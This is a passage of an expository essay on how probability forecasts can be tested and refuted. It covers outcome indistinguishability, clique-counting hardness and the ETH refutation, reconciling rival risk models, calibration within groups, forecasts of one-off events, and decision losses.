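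| Logistic regression | 84% | 0.15 | 73% | 0.16 |
| Random forest | 95% | 0.12 | 86% | 0.070 |
| XGBoost | 95% | 0.014 | 87% | 0.021 |

Random forests and XGBoost both combine many decision trees and are nearly equally accurate. But real labels were much easier to tell from labels simulated with the random forest's probabilities than from labels simulated with XGBoost's. The largest advantage any distinguisher could have is at least the separation, which was 0.12 for the random forest on digits. Accuracy counts only how often the top choice is right, and a classifier can choose the right digit while giving it far too little probability.

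XGBoost's low figures call for some caution because the distinguisher in this experiment was also an XGBoost model and may have missed the same patterns as the XGBoost classifier. A pass under this method means that one training procedure failed to find a difference with the data available.

### Better records can refute forecasts that were right

The new blood test refuted the best forecasts anyone could feasibly have made before it. Better records can refute even forecasts that equal p*. Suppose a hospital records only tumour stage, and 30% of stage II patients survive five years. A predictor that forecasts 0.3 for each of them passes every distinguisher that sees only the stage, even one with unlimited computing power, because 0.3 is p* for that record.

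Now suppose a nurse adds a note of whether each patient can climb a flight of stairs. Of the stage II patients, 40% can, and 60% of these survive. Only 10% of the others survive. The overall rate is still 30%, but a distinguisher that outputs 1 for patients who can climb the stairs and survive does so on 24% of real cases and 12% of simulated ones. Its advantage of 0.12 refutes forecasts that nobody could have refuted from the old records. The forecaster made no mistake with those records, but p* is the probability of survival for a person with a given record, so adding the note changed it.

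Dwork and colleagues distinguish records that lack the needed information, as here, from records that contain it in a form no feasible computation can interpret. They point out that people can sometimes easily supply better records, even when no program could extract the same information from the old ones.

A developer who records little is therefore hard to refute. An auditor who sees only the developer's files would never learn about the stairs, so auditors should be free to link those files to other information about the same people.

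### What queries cost the forecaster

Testers who can query the predictor can detect more, but satisfying them may require a far larger predictor. With sample access, each correction adds only one more distinguisher to the predictor. If each distinguisher may also make q queries about other patients, then to apply the latest correction to one patient, the predictor must compute its previous forecasts for q others, each of which may require still earlier forecasts for q more. Every correction can therefore multiply the predictor's size by q.

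Dwork and colleagues bound the predictor's size by s·q^O(1/ε²), where s is the size of a distinguisher, q is the number of queries it makes, ε is the tolerance, and the exponent is at most a constant times 1/ε². With a tolerance of 0.1, there can be up to 33 corrections. Two queries per distinguisher could then require 2³³, or about 8.6 billion, copies of the basic computation, and ten queries could require 10³³.

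If testers can read the predictor's code, the distinguishers must grow with the program, because a longer program takes longer to read. Suppose a distinguisher's size is the square of the combined length of the record and the program, and records are 100 bits long. The predictor's size is then about 10⁴ after one correction, 10⁸ after two, and 10³² after four. In general, for records of d bits, the limit on the predictor's size is d raised to the power 2^O(1/ε²), which is doubly exponential in 1/ε².

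As with sample access, these limits don't depend on how complex p* is. They are worst cases, and a lucky forecaster may need only a few corrections. But when the actual requirements are close to the limits, a predictor that satisfies the testers exists in theory but is impractical to build.

### Easy tests that demand hard answers

Dwork and colleagues show that if certain problems are as hard as computer scientists believe, then in some worlds no construction can avoid this growth, even though the testers do little work. In their proof, testers use the predictor's answers to easier questions to check its answers to harder ones.

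The main example is about cliques. In a network of people, a k-clique is a group of k people who all know each other. Suppose each record describes a network of 100 people and specifies a clique size, along with some of the binary digits of the number of cliques of that size. The outcome is 1 if an odd number of those digits are ones, and 0 otherwise. A tester who knows the right answer can output 1 whenever the outcome matches it. The outcome always matches in real cases, but in simulated cases it matches only with the probability that the forecast assigns to the right answer. A predictor can therefore pass only if its forecasts are nearly always close to the right answer.

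Among 100 people, a tester can count 3-cliques directly by checking all 161,700 groups of three. To count 4-cliques, the tester uses the predictor to find how many 3-cliques there are among each person's acquaintances. One query for each binary digit of that number is enough. Adding up the 100 results counts every 4-clique four times, once for each member, so the tester divides by four.

The same method gets from 4-cliques to 5-cliques, and so on. For 10-cliques, checking every group of ten people would mean going through about 17 trillion groups, but the tester needs only 100 counts of 9-cliques from the predictor. No tester counts large cliques without help, but a predictor that satisfies all the testers must be able to. Fortnow and Vohra's factoring test relies on a similar gap between checking an answer and finding it.

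The predictor can make occasional mistakes and still pass, and those mistakes could break this chain. If 1% of its counts are wrong, a tester who uses 100 of them has a 63% chance that at least one is wrong. Dwork and colleagues deal with this using a method that Oded Goldreich and Guy Rothblum published in 2018. The tester replaces a question about one particular network with several questions about random networks, which the predictor nearly always answers correctly, and reconstructs the original answer from the replies.

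### Is counting cliques still hard?

The proof assumes that, for some constant α above zero, no randomised algorithm can count the k-cliques in a network of n people in time that grows more slowly than n^(αk). Under this assumption, for each k there is a world and a class of distinguishers that take about d³ time and make about d queries on networks of d people. No predictor that runs appreciably faster than d^(αk) can satisfy these distinguishers with a tolerance ε of 1/(100k), which is 0.001 for 10-cliques. The exponent in this lower bound grows like 1/ε, while the exponent in the upper bound grows like 1/ε², so the true exponent may lie anywhere between them.

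When Dwork and colleagues wrote their paper, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) supported this assumption. ETH concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions, each on three yes-or-no variables, can all hold at once. Under ETH, the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis with algorithms whose running time has an exponent that grows slightly more slowly than the number of variables.

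ETH had supported the assumption because a fast way to find cliques would also solve 3-SAT quickly. The reduction splits the m conditions of a 3-SAT problem into k batches and draws a point for every way to satisfy a batch. It joins two points from different batches if they agree on the variables they share. All the conditions can hold together exactly when some k points are all joined to each other, forming a k-clique. Each condition can hold in seven ways, so there are about 7^(m/k) points per batch. Finding k-cliques among N points in time N^√k would therefore solve 3-SAT in time of about 7^(m/√k), which ETH ruled out for large k. Counting cliques is at least as hard as finding them, and a version of ETH that covers randomised algorithms extended the argument to those algorithms.

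This reasoning turns a fast clique algorithm into a fast 3-SAT algorithm, but not the other way round. Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) makes the general point that the failure of ETH doesn't make its implications false. Molter's *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) explains why the new algorithms do not transfer directly. Translating a clique problem into 3-SAT-like conditions either needs too many variables or produces ever-longer conditions, and either one cancels the gain.

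Researchers have found faster clique algorithms since then, but none fast enough to contradict the assumption. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, discuss a new method by Virginia Vassilevska Williams and Or Zamir for finding k-cliques. On the networks they consider, it improves only the constant in the exponent, which the assumption allows because it holds as long as α is above zero. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) presents an algorithm that beats exhaustive search for cliques in hypergraphs, where each link joins three or more points. This refutes the claim that no algorithm could save any fixed power of n, which is much stronger than the assumption about counting cliques.

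The assumption also can't rest on a version of ETH about counting solutions, because the new algorithms count them as well. It could rest on the k × k Clique Hypothesis, proposed by the computer scientist Stefan Szeider. The problem is to find a clique with one member from each row of a network arranged in a grid of k rows and k columns. The hypothesis is that no algorithm improves on trying all k^k choices by more than a constant factor in the exponent. Molter reports Szeider's proof that this would rule out finding k-cliques in time n^o(k), even with an extra factor that depends only on k. Brunner and colleagues note that the new clique algorithm doesn't affect the hypothesis. But the hypothesis is itself a conjecture about cliques, so it gives less independent support than ETH did.

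Molter uses a weaker assumption, FPT ≠ W[1], which implies that no fixed power of n is enough to find cliques of every size k, even with an extra factor that depends only on k. An exponent such as √k might still be enough, so this assumption would not give the full lower bound. Dwork and colleagues also suggest variants of two other problems, k-SUM and k-orthogonal-vectors, as replacements for clique counting in their proof. These are no safer, since the usual argument for the hardness of orthogonal vectors relied on a stronger form of ETH, and researchers have refuted the standard hypothesis about 3-SUM.

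Dwork and colleagues also have a second hardness result, which assumes BPP ≠ PSPACE instead of ETH. BPP is the class of problems that a fast randomised program can solve with a small chance of error, where "fast" means that the running time is at most some fixed power of the input's length. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes. Nearly all computer scientists believe that PSPACE is larger, though nobody has proved it, and the new 3-SAT algorithms are still far too slow to affect the question. If PSPACE is larger, there are worlds in which fast testers with query access reject every fast predictor. This result needs a weaker assumption than the first, but it is also weaker. The tolerance must shrink as the records get longer, and simulating the world may take exponential time, whereas a computer can simulate the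 clique world efficiently.

### Should auditors be able to query the program?

Courts in the United States often use risk scores for defendants, and developers may offer auditors only a file of past forecasts and outcomes. Dwork and colleagues present their hardness results as the first scientific grounds for demanding that auditors also be able to query the program. They argue that auditors who can query it may perform much stronger tests with the same amount of computation.

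The proof supports that claim for some worlds, and the sibling example shows how it could apply to real people. But a world whose outcomes depend on counting cliques is contrived, and the proof doesn't show how much an auditor would gain by querying an ordinary risk score. The refutation of ETH has also removed the best-known support for the proof's main assumption.

A large archive of past forecasts can replace some queries. An auditor who finds an elder sibling's forecast in the archive can compare it with the younger sibling's outcome without running the program. The auditor needs queries to get forecasts for cases that are not in the archive, including made-up ones like the random networks in the proof.

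The value of access to the program depends on when the auditor queries it. As the ten-bit note showed, an auditor who queries the program first and takes away only a short summary can detect nothing that a somewhat larger class of sample-access distinguishers could not. By Hoeffding's inequality, with a margin of 0.05, each extra bit in the summary requires about 139 more cases, so ten bits raise the number needed for 1,000 distinguishers from 2,120 to about 3,500. A single supervised session with the software, followed by a written report, is therefore a poor substitute for access that continues while the auditor examines individual cases. The equivalence is of little practical use if the auditor can take away a huge file of forecasts, since a million bits would require about 139 million cases.

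Auditors also have more ordinary reasons to want queries, and these do not depend on any conjecture about computing. They can check that the archive came from the program now in use and that the developer did not leave out embarrassing cases. They can also change one entry in a file, such as the postcode, and see whether the forecast changes. Outcome indistinguishability does not help with that last check, because a person with an altered postcode has no outcome to compare with the forecast.

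Given the hardness results, developers can also fairly complain that there may be no usable program that passes every fast test with query access, however honest and skilled they are. With sample access, a passing predictor of moderate size always exists, though it may be hard to find. A regulator who grants query access should therefore state the class of tests and the tolerance beforehand. The regulator should also treat a failure first as an error to correct, since it doesn't prove that the developer was negligent or that a better program was available.

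## What an unrefuted forecast says about one individual or one isolated event

Suppose two companies, Oak and Elm, sell predictors for the illness in the example with four patient groups. A regulator has tested both predictors with distinguishers that use a patient's age or clinic, but not age and clinic together, and has refuted neither predictor.

| Group | Oak's forecast | Elm's forecast |
|---|---|---|
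| Young, clinic A | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Young, clinic B | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Old, clinic A | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Old, clinic B | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Ruth is young and goes to clinic A, so Oak puts her risk at 20% and Elm puts it at 30%. If her doctor offers a preventive drug to everyone whose risk is above 25%, Ruth gets it only if the clinic bought its forecasts from Elm. Both companies' forecasts passed the regulator's tests, but at most one of them can be right about Ruth's own risk, and perhaps neither is.

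Real patients are in the same position. Guidelines recommend aspirin for people at high risk of coronary heart disease but not for people at low risk, and doctors can estimate that risk with any of several validated scores based on similar facts. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (Chang, Diana and Tolbert, 2024) describes a comparison of three such scores on a nationally representative population. For at least 60% of the patients who might receive aspirin, the recommendation depended on the choice of score. The scores agreed more often about men than about women.

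Computer scientists use the term predictive multiplicity for cases where models that are about equally accurate give different predictions for the same person. Chang and colleagues regard it as another form of the reference class problem, with several equally good models in place of several groups.

### Using the disagreement as a test

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, prove that people who agree on the data can't go on disagreeing about the probabilities for large numbers of individuals, because they can use the disagreement to find a group on which to check their forecasts against the data.

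Elm's forecasts are higher than Oak's for young patients at clinic A and old patients at clinic B. These patients are half the population, and their average forecast is 0.6 from Elm and 0.5 from Oak. If the records show that half of them fell ill, Elm's forecasts for them are 0.1 too high on average, so Elm lowers each one by 0.1, to 0.2 and 0.8. For the other patients, Elm's average is 0.4 and Oak's is 0.5. If half of these patients fell ill too, Elm raises its forecasts for them by 0.1, to 0.4 and 0.6. The companies now agree about everyone, and both put Ruth's risk at 20%. They found the right combination of age and clinic by comparing their forecasts, so nobody had to think of it.

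Real cases are usually messier, since two models may differ by a lot for some people and a little for others, and each may be wrong somewhere. But the same reasoning works in general. Suppose Oak's and Elm's forecasts differ by at least 0.2 for 20% of people. Oak's forecast is higher for some of these people and Elm's is higher for the rest, so at least one of these two groups contains at least 10% of the population. Within that group, one company's average forecast is at least 0.2 above the other's. The real rate must be at least 0.1 away from at least one of these averages, so measuring it shows that at least one company is wrong by at least 0.1.

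That company then adds its average error for the group to each of its forecasts for the group. If the forecasts were too low by Δ on average, this reduces the group's average squared error by exactly Δ². Here Δ² is at least 0.01 and the group is at least 10% of the population, so the average squared error over the whole population falls by at least 0.001.

The companies compare their forecasts again and repeat the process until they differ by 0.2 or more for fewer than 20% of people. If neither company starts out worse than a predictor that always says 50%, their average squared errors add up to at most 0.5, so there can be at most 500 corrections. Roth and colleagues round each correction to a value from a fixed list, which halves the guaranteed improvement per correction and raises the maximum to 1,000. The rounding limits how many different models the procedure can produce, and they use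 this limit to prove that results from a sample carry over to the population.

The companies need cases that neither of them used to build its model. The number they need doesn't depend on how complicated the models are or how much each record contains. Roth and colleagues say their results would be the same if each record gave the position of every molecule in a person's body. But the number does depend on how closely the companies want to agree. If they accept differing by ε or more for a share α of people, the number of cases that suffices grows like 1/(α³ε²). Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is about 3,000 cases if α and ε are both 0.2, 100,000 if both are 0.1, and ten billion if both are 0.01. Fewer might be enough in practice.

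Roth and colleagues conclude that if two equally accurate models differ substantially, at least one of them can be improved. Data scientists often find such pairs that they cannot improve because they search only among models of a fixed form, such as decision trees of limited depth. Attaching a list of corrections to a decision tree makes it more accurate, but the result no longer has that form.

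The result also limits de Finetti's view that doctors with the same records are free to disagree. If two doctors give widely different forecasts for a fifth of their patients and have enough records, they can find a large group of patients for whom at least one doctor's forecasts are wrong on average.

### Agreement without truth

If the clinic had been choosing between Elm and a third company with identical forecasts, it would have had no disagreement to investigate. Both companies would have put Ruth's risk at 30%, although 20% of patients with her record fall ill.

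Roth and colleagues say that their procedure guarantees agreement but not truth. In their version of the predetermined world, God randomly picks half of all days to be rainy before time begins. Two forecasters who give a 50% chance of rain every day agree, and no records of rain will refute them. They would have to abandon that forecast if someone else consistently made more accurate forecasts for new days. The procedure stops correcting the available models once they agree, even if they are still far from p*.

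A correction that improves a model on average can still make some forecasts worse. When a company adds 0.1 to its forecasts for a whole group, it also adds 0.1 to any that were already right, so someone in that group might reasonably prefer the old model.

Agreement may also be temporary, because a new company can always enter with a different model. Roth and colleagues suggest attaching a fixed set of cases to a model, so that anyone can challenge the model by naming a group for which its average is wrong. The model's owner accepts the challenge if the group and the error are both large enough. Each accepted challenge reduces the squared error, so only a limited number can be accepted, however many people try. Ruth's 20% would then be the forecast that has survived the challenges so far.

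### Kasey

Suppose the procedure has brought two models' forecasts to within one percentage point of each other for 99% of people, but the models still give very different risks for Kasey, who is in the other 1%. Their agreement about almost everyone else may not help him decide which risk to believe.

Roth and colleagues raise this objection themselves and admit that they can say nothing about Kasey's true probability. They answer that few people are in his position, so institutions can treat these cases with more care, for example by sending them to a panel of experts. If Kasey clearly prefers one outcome, as a prisoner hoping for parole does, an institution could use whichever forecast is better for him.

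This policy is sensible for parole but less helpful for aspirin or preventive surgery, where neither a high nor a low forecast is clearly in the patient's favour. One percent can also be a lot of people, such as 600,000 in a country of 60 million.

The people the two models disagree about may also have something in common. If 1% of the population has a rare disease, the models can disagree about every patient who has it and still meet the standard. Roth and colleagues prove that the models' average forecasts for a group can differ by at most α divided by the group's share of the population, plus ε. With α and ε both at 0.01, the averages can differ by at most 0.03 for half the population and 0.11 for a tenth of it. For a group that makes up 1%, the limit is 1.01, which rules out nothing because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. And if the sample contained too few people like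 Kasey, there may be many more of them in the population than the guarantee suggests.

### Dawid's theorem about the long run

Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, proved that stricter tests would leave no lasting disagreement. His forecasters work through an endless sequence of events, which can be as different as a storm and a loan. They must compute each forecast from a stated body of information and be calibrated on every set of events that a computer program could select from the same information before seeing the outcomes. The difference between the forecasts of any two forecasters who meet this standard shrinks to zero as the sequence continues.

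The main idea is the same as in reconciliation. Suppose Oak's forecast exceeded Elm's by more than 0.1 on infinitely many days. A program could compute both forecasts every day and select exactly those days. To be calibrated on them, each company's average forecast would have to match the frequency of rain on those days. But the two averages would differ by more than 0.1, so at least one company would not be calibrated.

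Dawid suggests that the values such forecasters agree on can count as the correct, objective probabilities for that sequence. But these values depend on the information used. He later described a checklist that sorts offenders into nine categories by their risk of violence. If a forecaster knows only the category, the valid forecast for each person is the rate of reoffending in their category. With more information, the valid forecasts would be different. The agreed values also don't have to equal p*. Roth and colleagues point out that if God picks the rainy days at random, the theorem gives 50% as the only forecast for every day in the long run, because no program could compute God's choices.

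None of this determines Ruth's risk. A calibrated forecaster could change the first million forecasts to 0% and still be calibrated in the limit, because a million errors do not affect the long-run averages of an endless sequence. Each person has a finite position in the sequence, so anyone's forecast could be changed in this way. Dawid accepts that the theorem therefore does not give a definite risk to any individual.

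The condition that a program must be able to select the events also excludes nothing when the record is finite. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Vovk remarks that requiring a strategy to be computable can replace specifying it in advance when the sequence is infinite. But if there are only 100 days, a program can contain a list of the days on which it rained and refute any forecaster who gave those days less than a 100% chance of rain. Testers with a finite record therefore have to name a limited class of tests beforehand, and two forecasters can pass every test in it while disagreeing, as Oak and Elm did.

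There may also be no available forecaster who meets Dawid's standard. An opponent who controls the weather can make any forecasting program fail it. Belot's *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* shows that the sequences on which a given forecasting system is calibrated are rare in a topological sense. Forecasters who randomize their forecasts can avoid this difficulty, but Dawid's theorem does not cover them.

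### What does a score of 8 mean for Emily?

People who think fair scores must be calibrated within groups often say that calibration makes scores "mean the same thing" for everyone. If a risk score is calibrated for Black people and for white people, a score of 8 out of 10 indicates an 80% risk for both. The philosopher Lily Hu argues in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) that this claim is mistaken, because everyone belongs to more than one group.

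In her main example, everyone in eight groups of equal size has a score of 8. The table shows how many of them turn out to have the outcome.

| | Black, aged 35 | Black, aged 20 | White, aged 35 | White, aged 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 80% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Women | 80% | 60% | 60% | 70% |

Among people with a score of 8, the rate is 80% for Black people, white people, 35-year-olds, 20-year-olds and every combination of race and age, but 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily is a 20-year-old white woman with a score of 8. Her risk seems to be 80% if we consider only her race or age, 67.5% if we consider only her sex, and 70% if we consider all three. We can't tell which number to use just from knowing that the score is calibrated by race.

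Hu argues that checking more groups, as multicalibration does, fully solves the problem only if the right group for each person is among them. Only perfect scores can be calibrated within every possible group, because with any other scores one can form a group of the people for whom they were wrong. She adds that someone who knew the right group for each person could look up its rate and would not need calibration to interpret the score.

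A defender might say that calibration only ensures that scores mean the same thing on average. Hu replies that this is "cold comfort" to Emily, who has her own individual score.

A better defence gives up the idea that each person has a single right group. Requiring calibration in every group would refute even correct forecasts of chance events, as the tester did by listing the survivors after five years. Only groups that someone can pick out from the records beforehand can provide a competing number for Emily.

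The records in Hu's example include sex, so the forecaster should add it to the collection of groups and change Emily's forecast to 70%. If the forecaster does the same for everyone, the conflict disappears. Among people with a forecast of 70%, the rate is then 70% for women, white people, 20-year-olds and any combination of these. A forecast of 70% then means that no group in the stated collection gives a reason to prefer another number for people with this forecast. In practice, this holds only for groups that are large enough to measure.

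Hu is right that calibration by race alone, or by any short list of groups, doesn't establish what a score means for one person. The defence works only if the score has a more modest meaning, one that new facts can change. For example, if Emily has a disability that affects her risk but isn't in the records, the 70% is out of date.

Dawid reaches a similar position. He thinks that if a forecaster's probabilities have passed a suitable set of tests, other people may have "some limited confidence" in the probability given for a particular prisoner. He expects more detailed information to make forecasts sharper but harder to validate, and suggests that the law could specify which facts a risk assessment should use. A prisoner could then appeal on the grounds that the assessment left out something important, but would have to make the case for including it.

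### An event with no others like it

Ruth, Kasey and Emily can at least be compared with other people, but finding comparisons for the first human landing on Mars is harder. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that the landing will happen before 2040. Outcome indistinguishability does not apply to this forecast by itself, because the definition requires either a population to draw from or a long series of rounds, and here there will be only one case.

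By Cournot's principle, a critic who neglects probabilities below 1 in 1,000 could reject a 0.05% forecast of a crewed Mars landing if people landed there by the deadline. That critic could not reject any forecast between 0.1% and 99.9%, whatever happened.

If the forecaster keeps revising the forecast, a sceptic can bet on the revisions, as with the doctor's survival forecasts. Suppose the Mars forecast keeps swinging between 30% and 70%. Starting with £1 when the forecast is 30%, the sceptic can buy tickets at 30p that pay £1 if the landing happens, then sell them for 70p each when the forecast rises. Tickets that pay £1 if there is no landing then cost 30p, so the sceptic can buy those and sell them for 70p each when the forecast falls again. Each swing multiplies the sceptic's money by 7/3, so after five swings the sceptic has about £69. This gain is strong evidence that the revisions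 were bad, but it doesn't show whether the right number was 30%, 70% or something else.

Even an excellent record on other questions doesn't test a forecast about an isolated event, though people usually cite such a record to defend the forecast. Suppose the Mars forecaster has also given a 30% chance to 1,000 other events, including elections, storms and court rulings, and 300 of them happened. If the forecaster had said 90% for Mars, the expected number of events to happen, out of all 1,001, would have been only 0.6 higher, while chance alone typically moves that number by about 14.

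To apply the record to Mars, we have to treat the Mars question as a random draw from questions like the other 1,000. This is another choice of reference class, and a different choice may give a different answer. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 questions looked more than ten years ahead, and only five of those events happened. If 295 of the other 950 events happened, or 31%, the total would be 300 of 1,000 and the overall record would look perfect. But the forecaster would have been badly wrong about events more than ten years away, and the Mars question is about such an event.

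Using a forecaster's past record to judge a new forecast therefore assumes that the method works about as well on the new question as it did on the old ones. Past outcomes alone can't establish this. A defensive forecaster could have compiled the same record by correcting past errors, without knowing anything about elections or storms, and would have no way to correct errors about Mars before 2040. The assumption is easier to defend if we know how the forecaster arrived at the numbers and can see that the same reasoning applies to the new question.

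We can learn especially little about small probabilities from a forecaster's record. Suppose the events a forecaster gives a 1% chance really happen only 0.5% of the time. In 100 such forecasts, we would often see no events or one event whether or not the forecasts were right. In 2,000 such forecasts, which few people have made, we would expect 20 events and see about 10, a shortfall that correct forecasts would produce only about once in 100 times.

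All these difficulties arise in the dispute over the probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate for this century was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among "superforecasters", people with very good records on other subjects. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) object in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no past event is similar enough to supply a rate. They add that a good record on elections would not make people believe a forecaster who announced, without evidence, that aliens were about to land. They also calculate that a forecaster who never goes below 1% would need to make about a hundred million forecasts before a standard scoring rule reliably ranked them below someone who knew the true probabilities. A tester who looked only at the 1% forecasts would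 need far fewer, but still thousands. Defenders of such estimates reply that numbers are clearer than words like "negligible", that people can revise them as evidence arrives, and that anyone whom AI progress keeps surprising deserves less trust about its dangers. The last reply assumes that accuracy on some questions carries over to others. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that accuracy on them had almost no correlation with forecasts of long-term risks. So few short-term questions can't show that accuracy never carries over, but the result gives no reason to prefer either 3% or 0.38% over the other.

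## Whether an unrefuted forecast is safe to act on

Ruth's doctor has to offer or withhold the preventive drug even though no test can settle her own risk. Tests can still limit how badly a policy of acting on the forecasts turns out over many patients. Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2022) proved such a limit in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, using distinguishers that measure the losses from decisions.

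### A better rule would expose the forecasts

Whether to carry an umbrella is a simpler decision. Suppose the nuisance of carrying one on a dry day costs £1, and getting soaked without one costs £3. If the chance of rain is p, carrying the umbrella costs £(1 − p) on average and leaving it at home costs £3p, so it is worth carrying when p is above 25%.

Now suppose a forecaster says 30% every day, and it rains on 30% of days. Anyone who follows these forecasts always carries an umbrella, at an average cost of 70p a day. But half the days have a west wind, and it rains on 50% of those days and only 10% of the others. Carrying an umbrella only in a west wind costs 50p on west-wind days and 30p on other days, or 40p on average. The forecasts are calibrated, but, as Gopalan and Hu point out, calibration alone does not make forecasts useful.

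| Rule | Average cost with simulated rain | Average cost with real rain |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the forecasts | 70p | 70p |
| Carry an umbrella in a west wind | 80p | 40p |

The wind rule's success also refutes the forecasts. If the chance of rain were 30% whatever the wind, the rule would cost 80p a day. A distinguisher that outputs the rule's cost therefore averages 80p on simulated days and 40p on real ones, an advantage of 40p.

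The same reasoning works in general. Suppose the class contains a distinguisher that outputs the cost of following the forecasts, and one for each rival rule that outputs the cost of following that rule. Suppose also that none of them has an advantage above ε, which is now an amount of money. Write C for a rule's average cost with real outcomes and C̃ for its average cost with simulated ones. Then, for every rival in the class:

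1. C(forecasts) ≤ C̃(forecasts) + ε, because otherwise the cost of following the forecasts would refute them.
2. C̃(forecasts) ≤ C̃(rival), because the forecasts are the true probabilities of the simulated outcomes, and no rule that uses the same records can do better on average than acting on the true probabilities.
3. C̃(rival) ≤ C(rival) + ε, because otherwise the cost of the rival rule would refute the forecasts.

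Together these give C(forecasts) ≤ C(rival) + 2ε. If ε is 1p, acting as if the forecasts were true costs at most 2p a day more than following the best rival. The proof does not require the forecasts to be close to p*.

The result covers only the rules in the class. Someone with a barometer might do much better than someone who follows the forecasts or any rule based on the wind. In the predetermined world, following a forecast of 1/2 does about as well as any feasible rule, but far worse than a rule based on p*.

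### One forecaster for many users

People who act on the same forecast can have different losses from a bad decision. In Gopalan and Hu's umbrella example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day has a loss of 0.1 and getting wet has a loss of 0.9, so it is worth carrying one when the chance of rain is above 10%. Other people use the same forecast to decide whether to hold a party outdoors or turn off the sprinklers. Machine learning practitioners usually train a separate model for each set of losses. *Omnipredictors* (2021) showed that a single multicalibrated predictor can work for a large family of losses, even if its builder doesn't know them in advance. Such a predictor is called an omnipredictor.

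Any rule for when to carry an umbrella has the same real and simulated costs if the forecasts are right on average both for the days when people following it carry one and for the days when they don't. This holds whether a soaking costs £3 or £300. To check a rival rule, a tester therefore needs to know on which days people following it would carry an umbrella, but not what anyone's umbrella costs.

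The loss from following the forecasts depends in the same way on the days when the forecast is above the user's cutoff and the days when it is below, and calibrated forecasts are right on average for both. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that calibration, together with multi-accuracy for the groups the rivals pick out, is enough for every user whose losses are bounded. Users then apply their own cutoffs, and as *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) emphasises, the predictor does not need retraining.

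*Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) uses the fact that a cutoff can divide a fixed list of forecasts in only a few ways. Forecasts in multiples of 10% have 11 possible values, which a cutoff can divide in 12 ways, so 12 checks cover the cutoffs of any number of users.

Calibration with multi-accuracy also takes less computation to achieve than full multicalibration. Suppose each successful search for an error finds a pattern whose correlation with the forecast errors is at least 0.1, and the tolerance is also 0.1. Ignoring constants, the bounds that Gopalan and colleagues compare are 100 searches for calibration with multi-accuracy and a million for multicalibration.

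### Adding up the costs of a finite set of decisions

Höltgen reaches a related result without assuming a population or true probabilities. To work out in advance how well off a policy will leave them over a finite set of events, a person needs forecasts that add up to the right number of events within each set of equal utility, meaning events that matter equally to them. The sum of the expected utilities then equals the total utility the person receives.

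Suppose someone with the £1 and £3 costs carries an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 25%, and the next 100 days turn out as follows.

| Forecast | Days | Umbrella? | Wet days expected | Wet days observed | Cost expected | Cost observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | No | 5 | 5 | £15 | £15 |
| 40% | 30 | Yes | 12 | 14 | £18 | £16 |
| 70% | 20 | Yes | 14 | 12 | £6 | £8 |
| Total | 100 | | 31 | 31 | £39 | £39 |

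The forecasts of 40% and 70% are both wrong, but the total cost is exactly as expected. That is because this person treats all 50 of those days alike, and the forecasts for them add up to 26 wet days, the number observed.

The same forecasts would mislead someone considering a cutoff of 50%. They imply that this policy would cost £57 in total, but it would have cost £65, because the person would have gone without an umbrella on the 40% days, when it rained more often than forecast. Forecasts that are calibrated at each value avoid this problem for every cutoff, and Höltgen explains why people care about ordinary calibration in this way.

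If an umbrella is useless in a strong wind, the forecasts must be right for windy days taken separately. They would be enough to compare every possible pattern of carrying and not carrying an umbrella over the 100 days only if each forecast were 0% or 100% and correct.

Höltgen's condition concerns events that have not happened yet, so nobody can confirm that it holds when they make the decision. He thinks it is too much to expect calibration over a few very serious decisions, such as the choice of treatment for breast cancer, and suggests that people may reasonably be more risk-averse in those cases.

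### Averages and changing conditions

The 2ε in Gopalan and colleagues' result is also an average. If ε is 1p, the extra 2p a day could be £2 on one day in a hundred and nothing on the others.

The result can also fail when the population changes. Suppose a predictor gives every patient a 50% risk, but the real rates are 30% for the young and 70% for the old. In a population that is half old, the average forecast is right. At a new clinic where 80% of patients are old, the real rate is 62%, and a policy of treating patients whose forecast risk is above 55% will treat too few people. Testing the forecasts separately for each age group would have refuted this predictor before it reached the new clinic.

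*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) shows that a forecaster can extend the guarantee to a family of such shifts if someone specifies in advance how the mix of people might change. The extension doesn't help if the same kinds of people begin to have different outcomes, for instance because a new strain of a disease appears.

### Rare disasters

A tolerance that seems strict may be far too loose for a rare event. Suppose a river floods after 0.5% of heavy storms, and a forecaster always says 0%. No distinguisher that outputs 0 or 1 can have an advantage above 0.005, since the forecasts differ from the true rate by only that much. With a tolerance of ε = 0.01, the forecast of 0% therefore passes every possible test of this kind.

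Suppose a flood destroys £1 million of equipment unless the owner moves it beforehand, which costs £1,000. An owner who trusts the forecast never moves it and loses an average of £5,000 per storm, while always moving it would have cost £1,000 per storm.

This doesn't contradict the theorem. A tolerance of 0.01 on whether a flood happens allows an error of £10,000 in the average cost of leaving the equipment in place. The theorem then guarantees only that following the forecasts costs at most £20,000 per storm more than the best rival, which is twenty times the cost of moving the equipment. Gopalan and colleagues' bounds grow in proportion to the size of the possible loss, so a tester should set the tolerance in money. With a tolerance of £100, the forecast of 0% would clearly fail, because leaving the equipment in place really costs £5,000 per storm on average and the simulated cost is zero.

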